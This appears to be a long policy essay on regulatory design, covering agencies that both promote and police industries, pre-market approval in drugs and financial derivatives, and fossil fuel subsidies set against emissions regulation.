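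The separation lasted less than 15 years. In April 2026 the Department of the Interior announced that it would merge the two bureaus, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces New Agency Unifying BOEM and BSEE* (2026). Secretary Doug Burgum signed the merger order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, on 10 July. The department's stated reasons resemble those for creating MMS in 1982. It said that two bureaus meant two sets of executives and computer systems for one body of work, which now covers nearly 2,000 leases and more than 12,000 inspections a year. It also expects the merger to advance the administration's policy of "energy dominance".

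Burgum left the revenue office separate to avoid a conflict between those who regulate drilling and those who collect money from it. That fits the multitask model, since revenue is the easiest of the three goals to measure. But leases and permits are also easy to count, and one director is now responsible for both them and safety. The department defends this by saying that reviews traced Deepwater Horizon mainly to failures by the companies, not to the organisation of MMS. That argument is weak because safety inspectors exist to catch such failures.

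A better argument for the merger is that the rules written since 2010 remain in force, including those on blowout preventers, the devices that seal a well in an emergency. The Department of the Interior's *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration* promises "No Regulatory Rollbacks". The new director also has nine months to set clear lines of authority for safety enforcement, and must report within a year on measures to expand and modernise inspections. Even so, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that people who investigated offshore regulation in that period have warned that the merger could weaken oversight. Much will depend on whether inspectors can stop a project that the leasing staff want, which the order leaves the director to decide.

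### Ranking the two goals

Britain has tried to give regulators a promotional goal while ranking it below safety. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, its two main financial regulators must help the economy grow and compete internationally, but only as a secondary objective. They are the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises markets and how firms treat customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England whose first objective is still the safety and soundness of banks and insurers.

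A House of Lords committee examined the results in 2025. Its present chair, Baroness Noakes, presented the findings in a debate recorded in Hansard's *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective (FSR Committee Report)* (2026). The committee had heard that the regulators were averse to risk, flooded firms with requests for information and took far too long to approve applications. It found that neither the regulators nor the government could explain well how financial regulation affects growth. The official measures of progress mostly covered the regulators' own procedures. The committee was surprised to learn that nobody collected data on how much bank lending goes into productive investment.

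The regulators replied in June 2026. Woods (2026), then the head of the PRA, reported that the average time to approve a senior manager had fallen from 62 days to 28 in about a year. The PRA was cutting its staff by just under 10% and would hold its formal internal review of each firm every two years. It expected to save firms about £100 million in administrative costs over the present Parliament. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had also lowered its benchmark for the capital that banks hold to absorb losses, from 14% of their risk-weighted assets to 13%. The committee said it did so because risk measurement had improved and some banks had become less important to the system.

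The FCA's reply listed capital market reforms, better access to mortgages, and lighter reporting and supervision, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA and PRA report on progress in advancing secondary competitiveness* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee publishes FCA and PRA correspondence* (2026) adds that the FCA had changed the rules for listing companies and made it easier for ordinary investors to buy corporate bonds.

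In these replies, the promotional goal is the hard one to measure. Growth depends on many things besides bank supervision, and Woods acknowledged that its link with prudential regulation is "not yet fully understood". The regulators therefore report what they can count, such as days, forms and pounds saved. Noakes wants them to do more for growth, and she told the Lords that both they and the government should give up the "comfort blanket of operational efficiency". Faster approvals help the firms that apply, but approval times could keep improving for years without affecting the wider economy.

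The ranking has had some effect. The Lords committee asked the regulators to consider a formal staff exchange programme with financial firms. The PRA already arranges some exchanges, but it declined to set up a large scheme because that could compromise confidentiality and lead to regulatory capture. It is harder to say whether the ranking will hold when the two goals conflict less openly. A longer gap between reviews saves money immediately, but any harm it causes may stay hidden until a bank is in trouble.

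The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) combines promotion and policing for a different reason. Many countries accept its inspections, which check that nuclear material has not gone into weapons, partly because they get access to civilian technology in return. Under its 1956 statute, the agency must work to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and ensure, as far as it can, that countries do not use its help for military purposes. It does not license reactors, and its safety standards are mostly advisory, so it has less opportunity than the AEC had to trade safety for output. Its inspectors failed to find the secret weapons programme that Iraq ran until the Gulf War of 1991, but this was mainly because they visited only the sites Iraq had declared.

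### Whether separation helps

Famous failures are a poor guide to whether separating promotion from policing works, because people usually investigate an agency's structure only after a disaster in its industry. Carrigan therefore compared 144 American federal agencies, using scores that the White House budget office gave to almost every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. The scores, from 0 to 100, reflect how far programmes met their goals. He also used a survey in which federal employees said whether they knew how their work related to their agency's goals and priorities.

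| Type of agency | Number | Average score | Staff who strongly agree that they know how their work fits the goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Regulation and something else | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

The mixed agencies scored about 9.5 points below the rest, even after Carrigan allowed for agencies' budgets and political leanings. He also fitted a curve relating each agency's score to the share of its budget spent on regulation, and the curve is lowest at a share of a little under 40%. That estimate is less certain than the overall gap, but it suggests that a fairly even split between regulation and other work causes more trouble than a small sideline.

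Inside the mixed agencies, however, regulatory programmes scored 49.0 on average and the others 48.2. If these agencies regularly put promotion ahead of policing, their regulatory programmes should have scored lower than the others. Instead, both kinds of work suffered about equally, which looks more like general confusion about priorities than consistent favouring of the industry. The scores are limited evidence about safety because they measure whether programmes met the goals their agencies had set. The agencies' second function was also often something other than promoting the industry they regulated. Congress may also give mixed agencies harder work.

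Carrigan's later study, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), found that agencies with more programmes did worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or firms. A dual mandate creates this conflict by design, since the agency must inspect the same companies it is supposed to help. The usual remedies are to rank the two goals or to separate them, but ranking may lead staff to neglect the lower goal, and separation may lead to poor coordination.

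Separating the two roles can make things worse, mainly because it makes coordination harder. In *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), Carrigan used a formal model to show that when two missions compete but their tasks depend on each other, one agency can do better than two. Offshore, for example, the people who decide where companies may drill need to know what the inspectors have found there. Two bureaus can share that information, but each has its own managers and its own reasons to delay.

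Jack Devanney, who writes about the economics of nuclear power, has a more basic objection to separation. He argues that a regulator responsible only for safety loses nothing by refusing a useful reactor and has no reason to consider the harm from whatever people burn instead. Devanney once asked Indonesian nuclear regulators to weigh the dangers of nuclear power against those of coal. One replied that coal's problems were not their concern, because their job was to make nuclear power as safe as possible. Devanney would prefer to let the market find the balance through a well-defined compensation scheme. If a government agency has to do it, he thinks it should be responsible for both the power and its safety.

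Devanney points out that the US Atomic Energy Commission oversaw plants that produced some of the cheapest electricity ever. France built most of its reactors while its safety office sat inside the Ministry of Industry and the state utility in effect set its own standards. Japan built about 60 reactors in an average of under four years each, with a regulator inside the ministry responsible for the energy supply. All three countries later made their regulators independent, and he blames this change for the stagnation that followed.

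Japan made its nuclear regulator independent because of the 2011 Fukushima accident, which drove more than 100,000 people from their homes and led the country to shut down all its nuclear reactors for a time. Devanney warns that if regulators give safety too little weight, the public may reject the technology and lose its benefits, but much of that happened in Japan under the arrangement he recommends.

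The American record is also less clear than he suggests. Stricter regulation did add to costs and delays. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, the first reactor took six years to get from construction permit to operating licence, and the second, which got its permit in 1974, took thirteen. But orders for new reactors had slowed before Three Mile Island. Interest revived in the 2000s, and by 2010 utilities had applied to build 28 reactors. Most of those plans collapsed after a recession and a fall in the price of natural gas, neither of which an agency with a dual mandate could have prevented.

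Devanney is right that somebody has to weigh the benefits, but that does not require the regulator to promote the industry. A duty to consider what society loses when a reactor is refused is different from a target for how many to build. Congress came close to imposing such a duty in 2024, when it said the NRC must not limit nuclear power unnecessarily. Trump's goal of 400 gigawatts is close to a building target, although it is for the country as a whole and not for the NRC alone. Congress could also decide for itself how much risk is acceptable and leave the NRC to apply the standard, as in the first of Biber's remedies.

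Some of the pressure comes from how a regulator is funded, and legislators can change that without moving anyone to a new agency. Longstreth and colleagues suggest reducing or abolishing applicants' fees and funding the NRC from general taxation. They want to make licensing cheaper, but the change would also stop the NRC from earning more when a review takes longer, or losing money when one runs past the cap.

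## Approval before sale and its removal in financial markets

Whichever agency regulates an industry, the law must also set a default for whether products need approval before sale. In the United States, drug companies must wait for approval, while banks can usually sell a new financial contract at once. Futures exchanges also had to wait until 2000, when Congress ended the requirement because it wanted their industry to innovate and compete.

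### What a drug company has to prove

Under the American drug law of 1938, a company had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. If officials raised no objection within 60 days, the company could usually start selling the drug. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the market by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete. In other countries, thousands of children whose mothers had taken the drug in pregnancy were born with severe defects.

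Congress tightened the law in 1962. A company now had to wait for the FDA to approve its drug before selling it, and had to show that the drug worked, with "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The company first tests the drug on small groups of people, mainly for safety. It then usually gives the drug to patients chosen at random, while others get a placebo or an existing treatment. If the results are unclear, the drug stays off the market. Congress also applied the new standard to drugs already on sale, and the FDA eventually found about 1,000 of some 3,400 drugs ineffective.

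Requiring approval before sale delays good drugs along with bad ones, which harms patients who need the good ones. But it also helps companies whose drugs pass, because doctors cannot run their own trials and would otherwise have little reason to trust a new drug. That may be why the industry has accepted the rule for so long despite having eager customers, and why some proposals for frontier AI copy it.

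### The economic purpose test

A *derivative* is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as wheat, a currency or an interest rate. A farmer who worries in spring that wheat prices will fall can agree to sell the autumn crop at a fixed price. This agreement is a futures contract, and the farmer is using it to hedge, or reduce a risk that already exists. Two people with no wheat can speculate by signing an identical contract to bet on the price.

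The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which Congress created in 1974, used to approve new futures contracts before an exchange could list them. According to *An FDA for Financial Innovation* (Posner and Weyl, 2012), the exchange had to show that a contract served a legitimate economic purpose, such as hedging, and that traders would not use it mainly for speculation. The burden of proof was on the seller, as with drugs, but the standard was vague and the CFTC relaxed it during the 1990s.

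Banks had meanwhile built a much larger market in swaps, which they negotiated privately with each client. In a typical swap, one side pays a fixed rate of interest and the other pays a rate that moves with the market. Futures traded off an exchange were illegal, and there was a risk that a court would treat some swaps as futures and refuse to enforce them.

In 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), asked publicly whether privately traded derivatives needed more regulation. The Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission objected the same day. They worried that even asking would cast doubt on existing contracts, and bankers warned that business would move to London. Congress then barred the CFTC for several months from writing new rules on swaps.

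### The Commodity Futures Modernization Act

Congress settled the matter in December 2000 with the Commodity Futures Modernization Act. Its stated purposes included promoting innovation and making American financial firms more competitive, similar to the growth objective Britain later gave its regulators. The Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)* calls the law the most significant change to derivatives regulation in 25 years.

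For futures, Congress replaced approval with self-certification. An exchange could declare in writing that a new contract complied with the law and list it the next business day, and the CFTC had to find a reason to object. Most swaps between banks, companies and other large investors fell outside the CFTC's oversight. Congress also exempted these swaps from state gambling laws. This displacement of state law by federal law is called *preemption*.

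Supporters had a serious argument about safety as well as growth. If courts refused to enforce swaps during a crisis, banks that had relied on them for protection would suddenly be exposed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* records that critics thought unregulated derivatives could themselves threaten the global financial system.

Posner and Weyl measure what followed using figures from the Bank for International Settlements. Privately traded derivatives grew 522%, from $95.2 trillion in 2000 to $592 trillion in 2008. These are notional amounts, which traders use to calculate their payments, and far less money was at stake. Replacing all the contracts at the end of 2008 would have cost about $34 trillion.

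Growth was about 26% a year, compared with roughly 12% a year between mid-1998 and the end of 2000. The Act probably contributed to the faster growth, but much of the trading took place in London, where it did not apply.

### Credit default swaps and AIG

In a *credit default swap*, the buyer pays a regular fee and the seller promises to cover the loss if a borrower fails to repay a bond or loan. It works like insurance, except that the buyer does not have to own the debt. According to BIS figures, the notional amount of these swaps rose from about $6 trillion at the end of 2004 to $58 trillion at the end of 2007.

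The insurer American International Group (AIG) sold credit default swaps through a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products. By the end of 2007, the subsidiary had promised to cover losses on about $527 billion of loans and securities. It did not have to hold an insurer's reserves against them because state regulators did not treat the swaps as insurance. New York's insurance agency had declined to do so in 2000.

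AIG had little trouble with the roughly $379 billion of swaps it sold to banks, mostly in Europe, that wanted to hold less capital against their loans. Its worst losses came from about $78 billion of swaps on securities backed largely by American mortgages. AIG had to hand over cash as collateral if the securities lost value or if rating agencies downgraded AIG. Both happened in 2008, and by mid-September AIG was running out of cash. The Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion, and the government's total commitment later reached about $182 billion. Taxpayers made a profit on the rescue, but they had carried a risk that no public official had agreed to in advance.

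People still disagree about how much swaps contributed to the wider crisis. Most members of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, concluded in 2011 that the 2000 Act had been a turning point on the way to the crisis. Three dissenting members blamed a worldwide credit bubble and pointed out that European countries with different rules had suffered too.

AIG also lost more than $20 billion in a separate securities-lending business. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the sellers of swaps on its debt paid the roughly $5 billion they owed without much trouble. Homeowners would have defaulted on their mortgages even without credit default swaps, and swaps do little to explain why house prices fell. But they explain well why the damage spread so far, because they let investors place several bets on the same mortgages and concentrated losses in AIG, which had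 set little aside.

### What Dodd-Frank restored

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 brought swaps back under federal regulation. Standardised swaps must generally go through a clearing house, which becomes the counterparty to both sides and collects collateral from each as prices move. This makes it harder for a seller to build up obligations it cannot meet, as AIG did. Firms must also report their swaps, and large dealers must hold capital against them.

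Congress did not restore approval before sale, and exchanges can still certify their own contracts. In *From Reaction to Prevention*, law professor Saule Omarova objects that private firms still decide which products, and therefore which risks, enter the market. She adds that the Act does not directly limit the amount of risk, complexity or borrowing in private derivatives.

Congress raised the level of care required in derivatives trading but left the level of activity mostly to the market. The notional amount of privately traded derivatives had passed $700 trillion by mid-2024, although credit default swaps had shrunk to less than a fifth of their size in 2007. Posner and Weyl call the Act "an empty vessel" because Congress gave agencies the power to regulate without telling them much about how to use it.

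### An FDA for finance

Posner, a law professor, and Weyl, an economist, proposed requiring a government agency to approve new financial products before anyone could sell them. The agency would ask whether people were likely to use the product more for hedging or for speculation. Unlike the FDA after 1962, it would not review existing products, because that would take too much work.

Their case against speculation assumes that most people dislike risk. Suppose someone has $10,000 and values money by its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Betting $3,600 on a fair coin leaves the person with either $13,600 or $6,400. The square roots of those amounts average about 98.3, which is the square root of $9,665, so taking the bet is as bad as losing $335. A hedger whose income is already equally likely to be $13,600 or $6,400 would gain the equivalent of $335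 from a contract that fixed it at $10,000. Two speculators who bet with each other therefore lose the equivalent of $670 between them, and the gains of two such hedgers would offset that loss if whoever takes on the hedgers' risk can spread it at no cost.

Speculators usually trade because each thinks the odds are favourable. If a seller believes a share is worth $100 and a buyer believes it is worth $110, they can trade at $105 and both expect to gain $5, though at most one of them can be right.

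Posner and Weyl apply the test to credit default swaps. The agency would start by counting the people who lose money when the borrower defaults, mainly bondholders, and asking how else they could protect themselves. A bondholder could sell the bond and buy US Treasury bonds, so Posner and Weyl think the swap adds little as a hedge.

Next, the agency would estimate how many people would use the swap to bet. Betting against a company used to mean borrowing its bonds, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less, which required a lot of collateral. Swaps made such bets much cheaper, and Posner and Weyl expect most of the additional trading to be speculation. The buyer also takes on the risk that the seller will fail.

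If the balance were unclear, the agency would also ask whether the product helped businesses raise money or gave the public useful information. Posner and Weyl think credit default swaps do little of either, because they concern debts that already exist, and bond prices already indicate the risk of default. The agency would therefore have let people hold swaps only on bonds they owned, and banned all others, known as "naked" swaps.

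This probably undervalues the swap as a hedge. A bank may buy a swap on a customer's loan because selling the loan could offend the customer. A company that makes car parts would suffer if General Motors failed, even if it owned no General Motors bonds, so a naked swap could protect it. But regulators can restrict naked swaps without an approval agency. Since 2012 the European Union has largely banned naked swaps on government debt, with an exception for people hedging related risks.

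Omarova would also make the seller prove that a product has an economic purpose, but she adds two tests. The firm would have to show that it could manage the product's risks and that the product would not make the financial system as a whole more fragile. AIG might have passed the economic purpose test, since banks had reasons to want protection, but it should have failed the other two.

Posner and Weyl focus on the harm that speculators do to themselves and mostly set aside the danger to the wider system. Omarova mainly targets complexity that dealers create for profit. A bank earns most from a new product before its rivals copy it, and once they do, it has a reason to invent another whether or not anyone needs it. Requiring approval before sale would slow this cycle, and firms would have to keep reporting how customers used the products they had sold.

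### Why finance is harder to test than medicine

The economist John Cochrane thinks a financial FDA is a terrible idea. Drug regulators can define success and run a randomised trial, whereas people have argued for 400 years about where hedging ends and speculation begins. He challenges Posner and Weyl to measure hedging and speculation for even one existing security.

The economist Robert Shiller proposed securities that would pay out according to the growth of national economies, so that people could insure themselves against a recession. One calculation put the benefit at about $400 per American. The economist Alp Simsek then used disagreement among professional forecasters to estimate how much people would bet on such securities, and put the resulting loss at thousands of dollars per person.

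However, Simsek's result comes from a model, not from measurements of what traders did. An approval test based on it might also reject too many products. Cochrane doubts that many analysts who had all of a company's data except its share price could estimate that price to within a factor of ten. If disagreement on that scale counted against a product, ordinary shares might fail the test. Posner and Weyl accept that their agency would probably have rejected share options, whose prices the Federal Reserve now uses to gauge market uncertainty.

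Banks can also rewrite a contract in an afternoon, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same during years of trials. Cochrane points out that new products usually begin as a deal with one client and only later become standard, so it is hard to say when the seller should have applied for approval. Omarova thinks that whether licensing is feasible perhaps depends mainly on how "product" is defined. In *The Possibilities and Practicalities of Financial Product Preapproval*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professor Hilary Allen suggests classifying contracts in nested levels, as biologists classify organisms, so that a small variation would not need its own review.

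Many products also exist to get around a rule, like the swaps that let European banks hold less capital. Cochrane sees a "Catch 22" here, because if bank regulators and tax authorities can take ten years to notice how a product evades their rules, another panel of officials will not notice in advance. Posner and Weyl praise high-risk "junk" bonds for letting small companies borrow more cheaply. Yet in the 1980s, American savings banks that were allowed to buy only bonds used them to take risks like those of shares. Omarova's reporting requirement would help officials spot such uses sooner, but a product's first seller may not foresee them either.

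The third difficulty is that losses spread. Unlike a pill, a swap can become more dangerous as more people use it, and one that is harmless in small numbers can bring down a bank when everyone holds it. Pielke (2012), in *Why Regulation of Financial Innovation Cannot Follow an FDA Model*, agrees with The Economist that financial products can only be tested in the market. He proposes that regulators watch how people use products and step in when one becomes dangerous. This is sensible, but it requires data. Before 2008 regulators had little idea who owed what to whom in the swaps market, partly because Congress had put most of it outside their authority.

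Cochrane blames the crisis mainly on short-term debt, which lenders can withdraw all at once. On his account, an agency that screened new derivatives would have missed the worst danger, because such debt is centuries old. The objection is strong, although AIG's swaps behaved much like short-term debt, since buyers could demand cash just as AIG was running short of it.

### Event contracts

Self-certification is now central to a dispute about gambling. An event contract pays a fixed sum if something happens, such as a team winning a match or a party winning an election. Kalshi, an American company, runs a prediction market, which is an exchange for these contracts, under the CFTC's supervision. In 2012 Posner and Weyl thought there might be a good case for markets on politics, because their prices could help people plan, but not for markets on celebrities' lives.

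The Dodd-Frank Act let the CFTC block event contracts on war, terrorism, assassination, gaming and illegal activity if they were contrary to the public interest. On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a rule for using that power. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026), officials must begin a review within 10 days of a contract's listing and send the exchange their concerns in writing by day 15. The commissioners have until day 90 to ban the contract. If they do nothing, it can stay on the market, much as a drug could under the 1938 law.

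The CFTC will consider how useful a contract is for hedging, as it did under the old economic purpose test, along with the risks of manipulation and misuse of confidential information. It expects to reject nearly all contracts that pay out directly on war, terrorism or assassination. It makes no such presumption against sports contracts, although they are the ones states most want to stop.

States usually license and tax sports betting or ban it. Kalshi argues that its sports contracts are federal swaps and that state gambling law does not apply to them. One federal appeals court let the company keep offering them in New Jersey, according to Law360's *State Pols Urge Justices To Rein In Kalshi's Sports Offerings*. In August 2026 another court sided with Nevada and ruled that trading them is gambling, CBS News reported in *Court hands U.S. states a win* (2026). Ohio and 38 other states filed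 a brief urging the U.S. Supreme Court to hear New Jersey's case, according to Tupikova's *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court* (2026).

The CFTC has taken the industry's side. According to Vladeck's *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (2026), it sued Utah in late October to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. A day later, Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two founders with felonies. Law360 reported in *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* that the agency has also moved to write its "exclusive jurisdiction" over event contracts into its rules. If the CFTC wins, a company could offer sports bets nationwide on its own certification, whereas a bookmaker needs a licence in each state. Self-certification also relies on exchanges to tell the agency what they plan to list. In November, EconoTimes reported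 that the CFTC was examining whether Kalshi had properly notified it.

### Stablecoins

Congress has been more demanding with stablecoins, digital tokens that companies promise to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Cochrane's worry applies to them because holders who lose confidence may all want their money at once. In March 2023, the stablecoin USDC briefly fell below 90 cents after its issuer disclosed that $3.3 billion of its reserves were in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed.

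Under the GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, only licensed companies may issue stablecoins in the United States. They must back every dollar of coins with a dollar of cash, short-term government debt or similarly safe assets, and publish a monthly breakdown of their reserves. The licence covers the issuer and its reserves, as in Omarova's test of a firm's capacity, so officials do not have to guess whether people will use a coin to hedge or to speculate.

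The Act also promotes the industry. If a regulator has not decided on a complete application within 120 days, the company gets its licence automatically. The Treasury hopes that issuers will buy large amounts of government debt. But Congress forbade issuers to pay interest, partly to stop stablecoins from drawing deposits out of banks. Within weeks, banking groups complained that cryptocurrency exchanges could get around the ban by paying rewards to customers who held the coins.

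## Subsidising fossil fuels while regulating their emissions

Congress left the volume of derivatives trading mostly to the market, but governments try to increase the production and use of coal, oil and gas. They lease land and seabed to producers, give them tax breaks, hold down prices for consumers and plan future output. Meanwhile, their environmental agencies regulate emissions from chimneys and exhaust pipes.

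Regulating emissions works fairly well for soot and sulphur, because a power station with the right filters can burn the same coal and release much less of either. It works less well for carbon dioxide. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Underpriced and Overused*, Black, Celniak and colleagues (2025) point out that local pollution from a given fuel varies widely between countries, partly because their rules differ, while its carbon dioxide emissions hardly vary. A few plants capture the gas, but most users can emit less only by burning less fuel or switching to another one.

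### What counts as a subsidy

The IMF counts two kinds of subsidy. An *explicit subsidy* is the amount by which a fuel's price falls below its supply cost. For a country that could export the fuel, that cost includes the money it gives up by selling at home. Saudi Arabia, for example, sells natural gas to its own users at about 70% below the supply cost. Black and colleagues estimate that explicit subsidies totalled $725 billion worldwide in 2024, or 0.6% of economic output.

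An *implicit subsidy* is the damage from burning a fuel that its price does not cover. Black and colleagues first estimate an efficient price, which for households is

(supply cost + environmental cost) × (1 + general rate of consumption tax).

Estimates of implicit subsidies leave out consumption tax on fuel used by industry. Suppose a power company pays $3.50 for a gigajoule of coal, which is also what the coal costs to supply. Burning it does about $8 of damage through global warming and $5 through air pollution, figures close to those for India. The efficient price is $16.50. The explicit subsidy is zero because the company pays the full supply cost, and the implicit subsidy is the $13 of damage it doesn't pay for. Adding up implicit subsidies across 170 countries gives $6.7 trillion for 2024, about nine times the explicit total.

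Many people object to calling this a subsidy, since no treasury pays it. Axios's *The staying power of fossil fuel subsidies* (2023) called an earlier version of the estimate "a more abstract tally". Governments could not collect the whole sum, because people would buy less fuel at the higher price. Full pricing would raise revenue worth about 3.3% of world output in 2035, less than half of the subsidy projected for that year. Nearly a fifth of the combined total comes from traffic jams, road accidents and similar costs, some of which electric cars also cause.

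The estimate also depends on disputable values. Black and colleagues price carbon dioxide at $85 a tonne. They value a prevented death at $7.8 million in the United States and at much less in poor countries, so a death from coal smoke adds less to the total in India than in the United States. They acknowledge that "implicit subsidy" is a term of convenience and suggest that readers who dislike it say "underpriced environmental costs" instead.

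The alternative name is better because a government has to decide to pay an explicit subsidy, but it can leave damage unpriced by doing nothing. Buyers respond to a low price in the same way whatever the reason for it. The $725 billion is therefore evidence that governments promote fossil fuels, while the $6.7 trillion is mostly evidence that they fail to restrain their use.

Even the smaller figure leaves out some government support for fossil fuels, because the IMF counts a tax break for consumers only if it pushes the retail price below the supply cost, which is rare. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, instead lists individual policies and adds up their value, according to *Fossil Fuel Subsidies Explained* by the Canadian think tank IISD. Help for producers, such as favourable tax treatment of drilling, makes up only 10 to 15% of the IMF's explicit total.

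Ending explicit subsidies would cut carbon dioxide emissions in 2035 by only 6% compared with present policies, mainly because coal, the dirtiest fuel, receives little of these subsidies. Also charging users for the damage their fuel use causes would cut emissions by 46% and prevent about 1.1 million deaths from air pollution that year.

### What people get from the fuel

In the same model, more than half of the expected emissions would remain even if everyone paid the full cost. So for much of the coal, oil and gas that people burn, the benefit to the user exceeds the estimated damage, including damage to the climate.

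Fossil fuels bring the largest benefits where people have little energy. Roughly two billion people still cook with wood, charcoal, dung or other dirty fuels, and the World Health Organization attributes about three million deaths a year to the smoke in their homes. Bottled gas, a fossil fuel, is often the quickest replacement. China brought close to 800 million people out of extreme poverty over four decades while getting most of its energy from coal. Cheap energy was only one cause, and coal smoke killed many Chinese people over the same period, but it is hard to see how the country could have industrialised as fast without coal. Solar power has since become cheap enough to give poor countries a better alternative for much of their electricity.

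High energy prices also do harm quickly. Explicit subsidies reached $1.4 trillion in 2022, nearly twice their present level. The IMF's *Fossil Fuel Subsidies* attributes the rise to temporary measures and fixed prices as energy costs surged that year.

However, subsidising fuel is a wasteful way to help the poor because richer people use more of it. Black and colleagues found that the poorest fifth of households receive 8 cents of every dollar spent on explicit subsidies. Their figures, which cover 87 countries, imply that the richest tenth receive about 25 cents. Governments could protect poor households for a small part of the cost by paying them cash instead.

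### Planned production

The Production Gap Report's *2025 Report* (2025), by a group of research institutes, adds up governments' plans and projections for coal, oil and gas and compares them with climate targets. The plans for 2030 exceed the amount consistent with limiting global warming to 1.5°C by 500% for coal, 31% for oil and 92% for gas. Total planned output is more than 120% above the 1.5°C level and 77% above the 2°C level, according to Sierra's *The Gap Between Climate Targets and Fossil Fuel Production Is Wider*. Two years earlier, the gaps were 110% and 69%, according to WAME's *The Production Gap Report 2025* (2025).

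According to IISD, 17 of the 20 large producers that the report examines plan to increase output of at least one fossil fuel by 2030, and all 20 support production with money or policy. Six are working on production scenarios that fit their net-zero emissions targets, up from four in 2023.

Some of the fossil fuel that governments plan to produce may never be sold, because analysts expect world demand for coal, oil and gas to peak before 2030 under current policies. The 1.5°C target is also very demanding, so it is fairer to compare the production plans with governments' own pledges to cut emissions. The plans still exceed the production those pledges imply by 35% in 2030 and 141% in 2050.

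A government can promise to cut emissions and plan to drill more without breaking any rule, because international accounts assign emissions to the country that burns the fuel. Norway has taxed carbon dioxide since 1991 and promoted electric cars, but it exports nearly all of its oil and gas. Norwegian ministers can argue that other producers would replace any oil Norway left in the ground. That is partly true, but if every exporter makes the same argument, none of them will cut production.

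### Lock-in

Expansion also makes later restraint more expensive, which economists call *lock-in*. Suppose electricity from a new coal plant costs $70 per megawatt-hour, half for construction and half for fuel and running costs, while a cleaner source costs $75. The coal plant emits about a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so a charge of just over $5 a tonne would persuade an investor not to build it. Once built, the plant may run for 40 years. The construction money has already been spent, so the owner compares only the remaining $35 with the cleaner source's $75, and it would take a charge of more than $40 a tonne to close the plant.

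Workers and public budgets come to depend on the fuel as well. When Germany decided in 2020 to stop burning coal by 2038, it set aside up to €40 billion for mining regions and promised about €4 billion to the owners of lignite (brown coal) plants. Alaska pays nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, so a politician there who wants less drilling has to persuade voters who receive that money.

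Limiting climate change also means cutting emissions by a deadline. If the world emits 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and must keep future emissions to 400 billion, it can cut them in a straight line to zero over 20 years. If it emits at the current rate for another five years, it will use half of that allowance and have to reach zero in the following ten, with yearly cuts twice as large. By then it will also have built five more years' worth of power stations, pipelines and cars.

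### A price on carbon

A carbon price charges polluters for each tonne they emit. A government can set it as a tax, or it can cap total emissions and let companies trade permits. Either way, the price affects how much polluting activity takes place (the activity level) as well as how much care polluters take to limit emissions from it (the care level).

Charging $85 a tonne for carbon dioxide would add about 20 cents to the price of a litre of petrol, or about $240 a year for a driver who burns 1,200 litres. Buying a car that uses half as much fuel would save $120 of that, and so would driving half as far. A rule that requires efficient cars gives nobody a reason to drive less, and because it makes each trip cheaper, people may drive somewhat more. In the IMF's model, about a third of the fall in petrol use after a price rise comes from less driving, and the rest from more efficient or electric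 cars.

In 2013, Britain began taxing power stations' carbon emissions on top of the European permit price. Coal supplied about 40% of British electricity in 2012, and the last coal plant closed in 2024. European pollution rules and subsidies for wind power also contributed to this decline. Still, the British case suggests that a government can overcome lock-in if the carbon price is high enough and another fuel is available.

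Voters notice a carbon price and often dislike it. France abandoned a planned rise in fuel taxes in December 2018 after weeks of protests by the "yellow vests". Canada ended its carbon charge on consumers in 2025, even though it had returned most of the revenue to households. Black and colleagues accept that full pricing would be politically difficult and suggest alternatives such as performance standards, which avoid large rises in fuel prices but are less efficient and raise no revenue.

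The United States has never had a national carbon price. The House of Representatives passed a bill to cap emissions with tradable permits in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Federal regulation of greenhouse gases therefore came to depend on the Clean Air Act, a 1970 law written mainly with smog and soot in mind.

### The endangerment finding and its repeal

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at first refused to use that law against climate change. In 2007, the Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act and told the agency to decide, on scientific grounds, whether they endanger the public. In December 2009, the EPA concluded that six of them do. This *endangerment finding* was the legal basis for limits on vehicle emissions, and similar findings supported rules for power plants and oil and gas facilities.

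The vehicle rules limited the average emissions per mile of the cars a manufacturer sold, but not how many cars it sold, how far people drove them or how much oil anyone pumped. The Trump administration considered even these narrow rules too costly.

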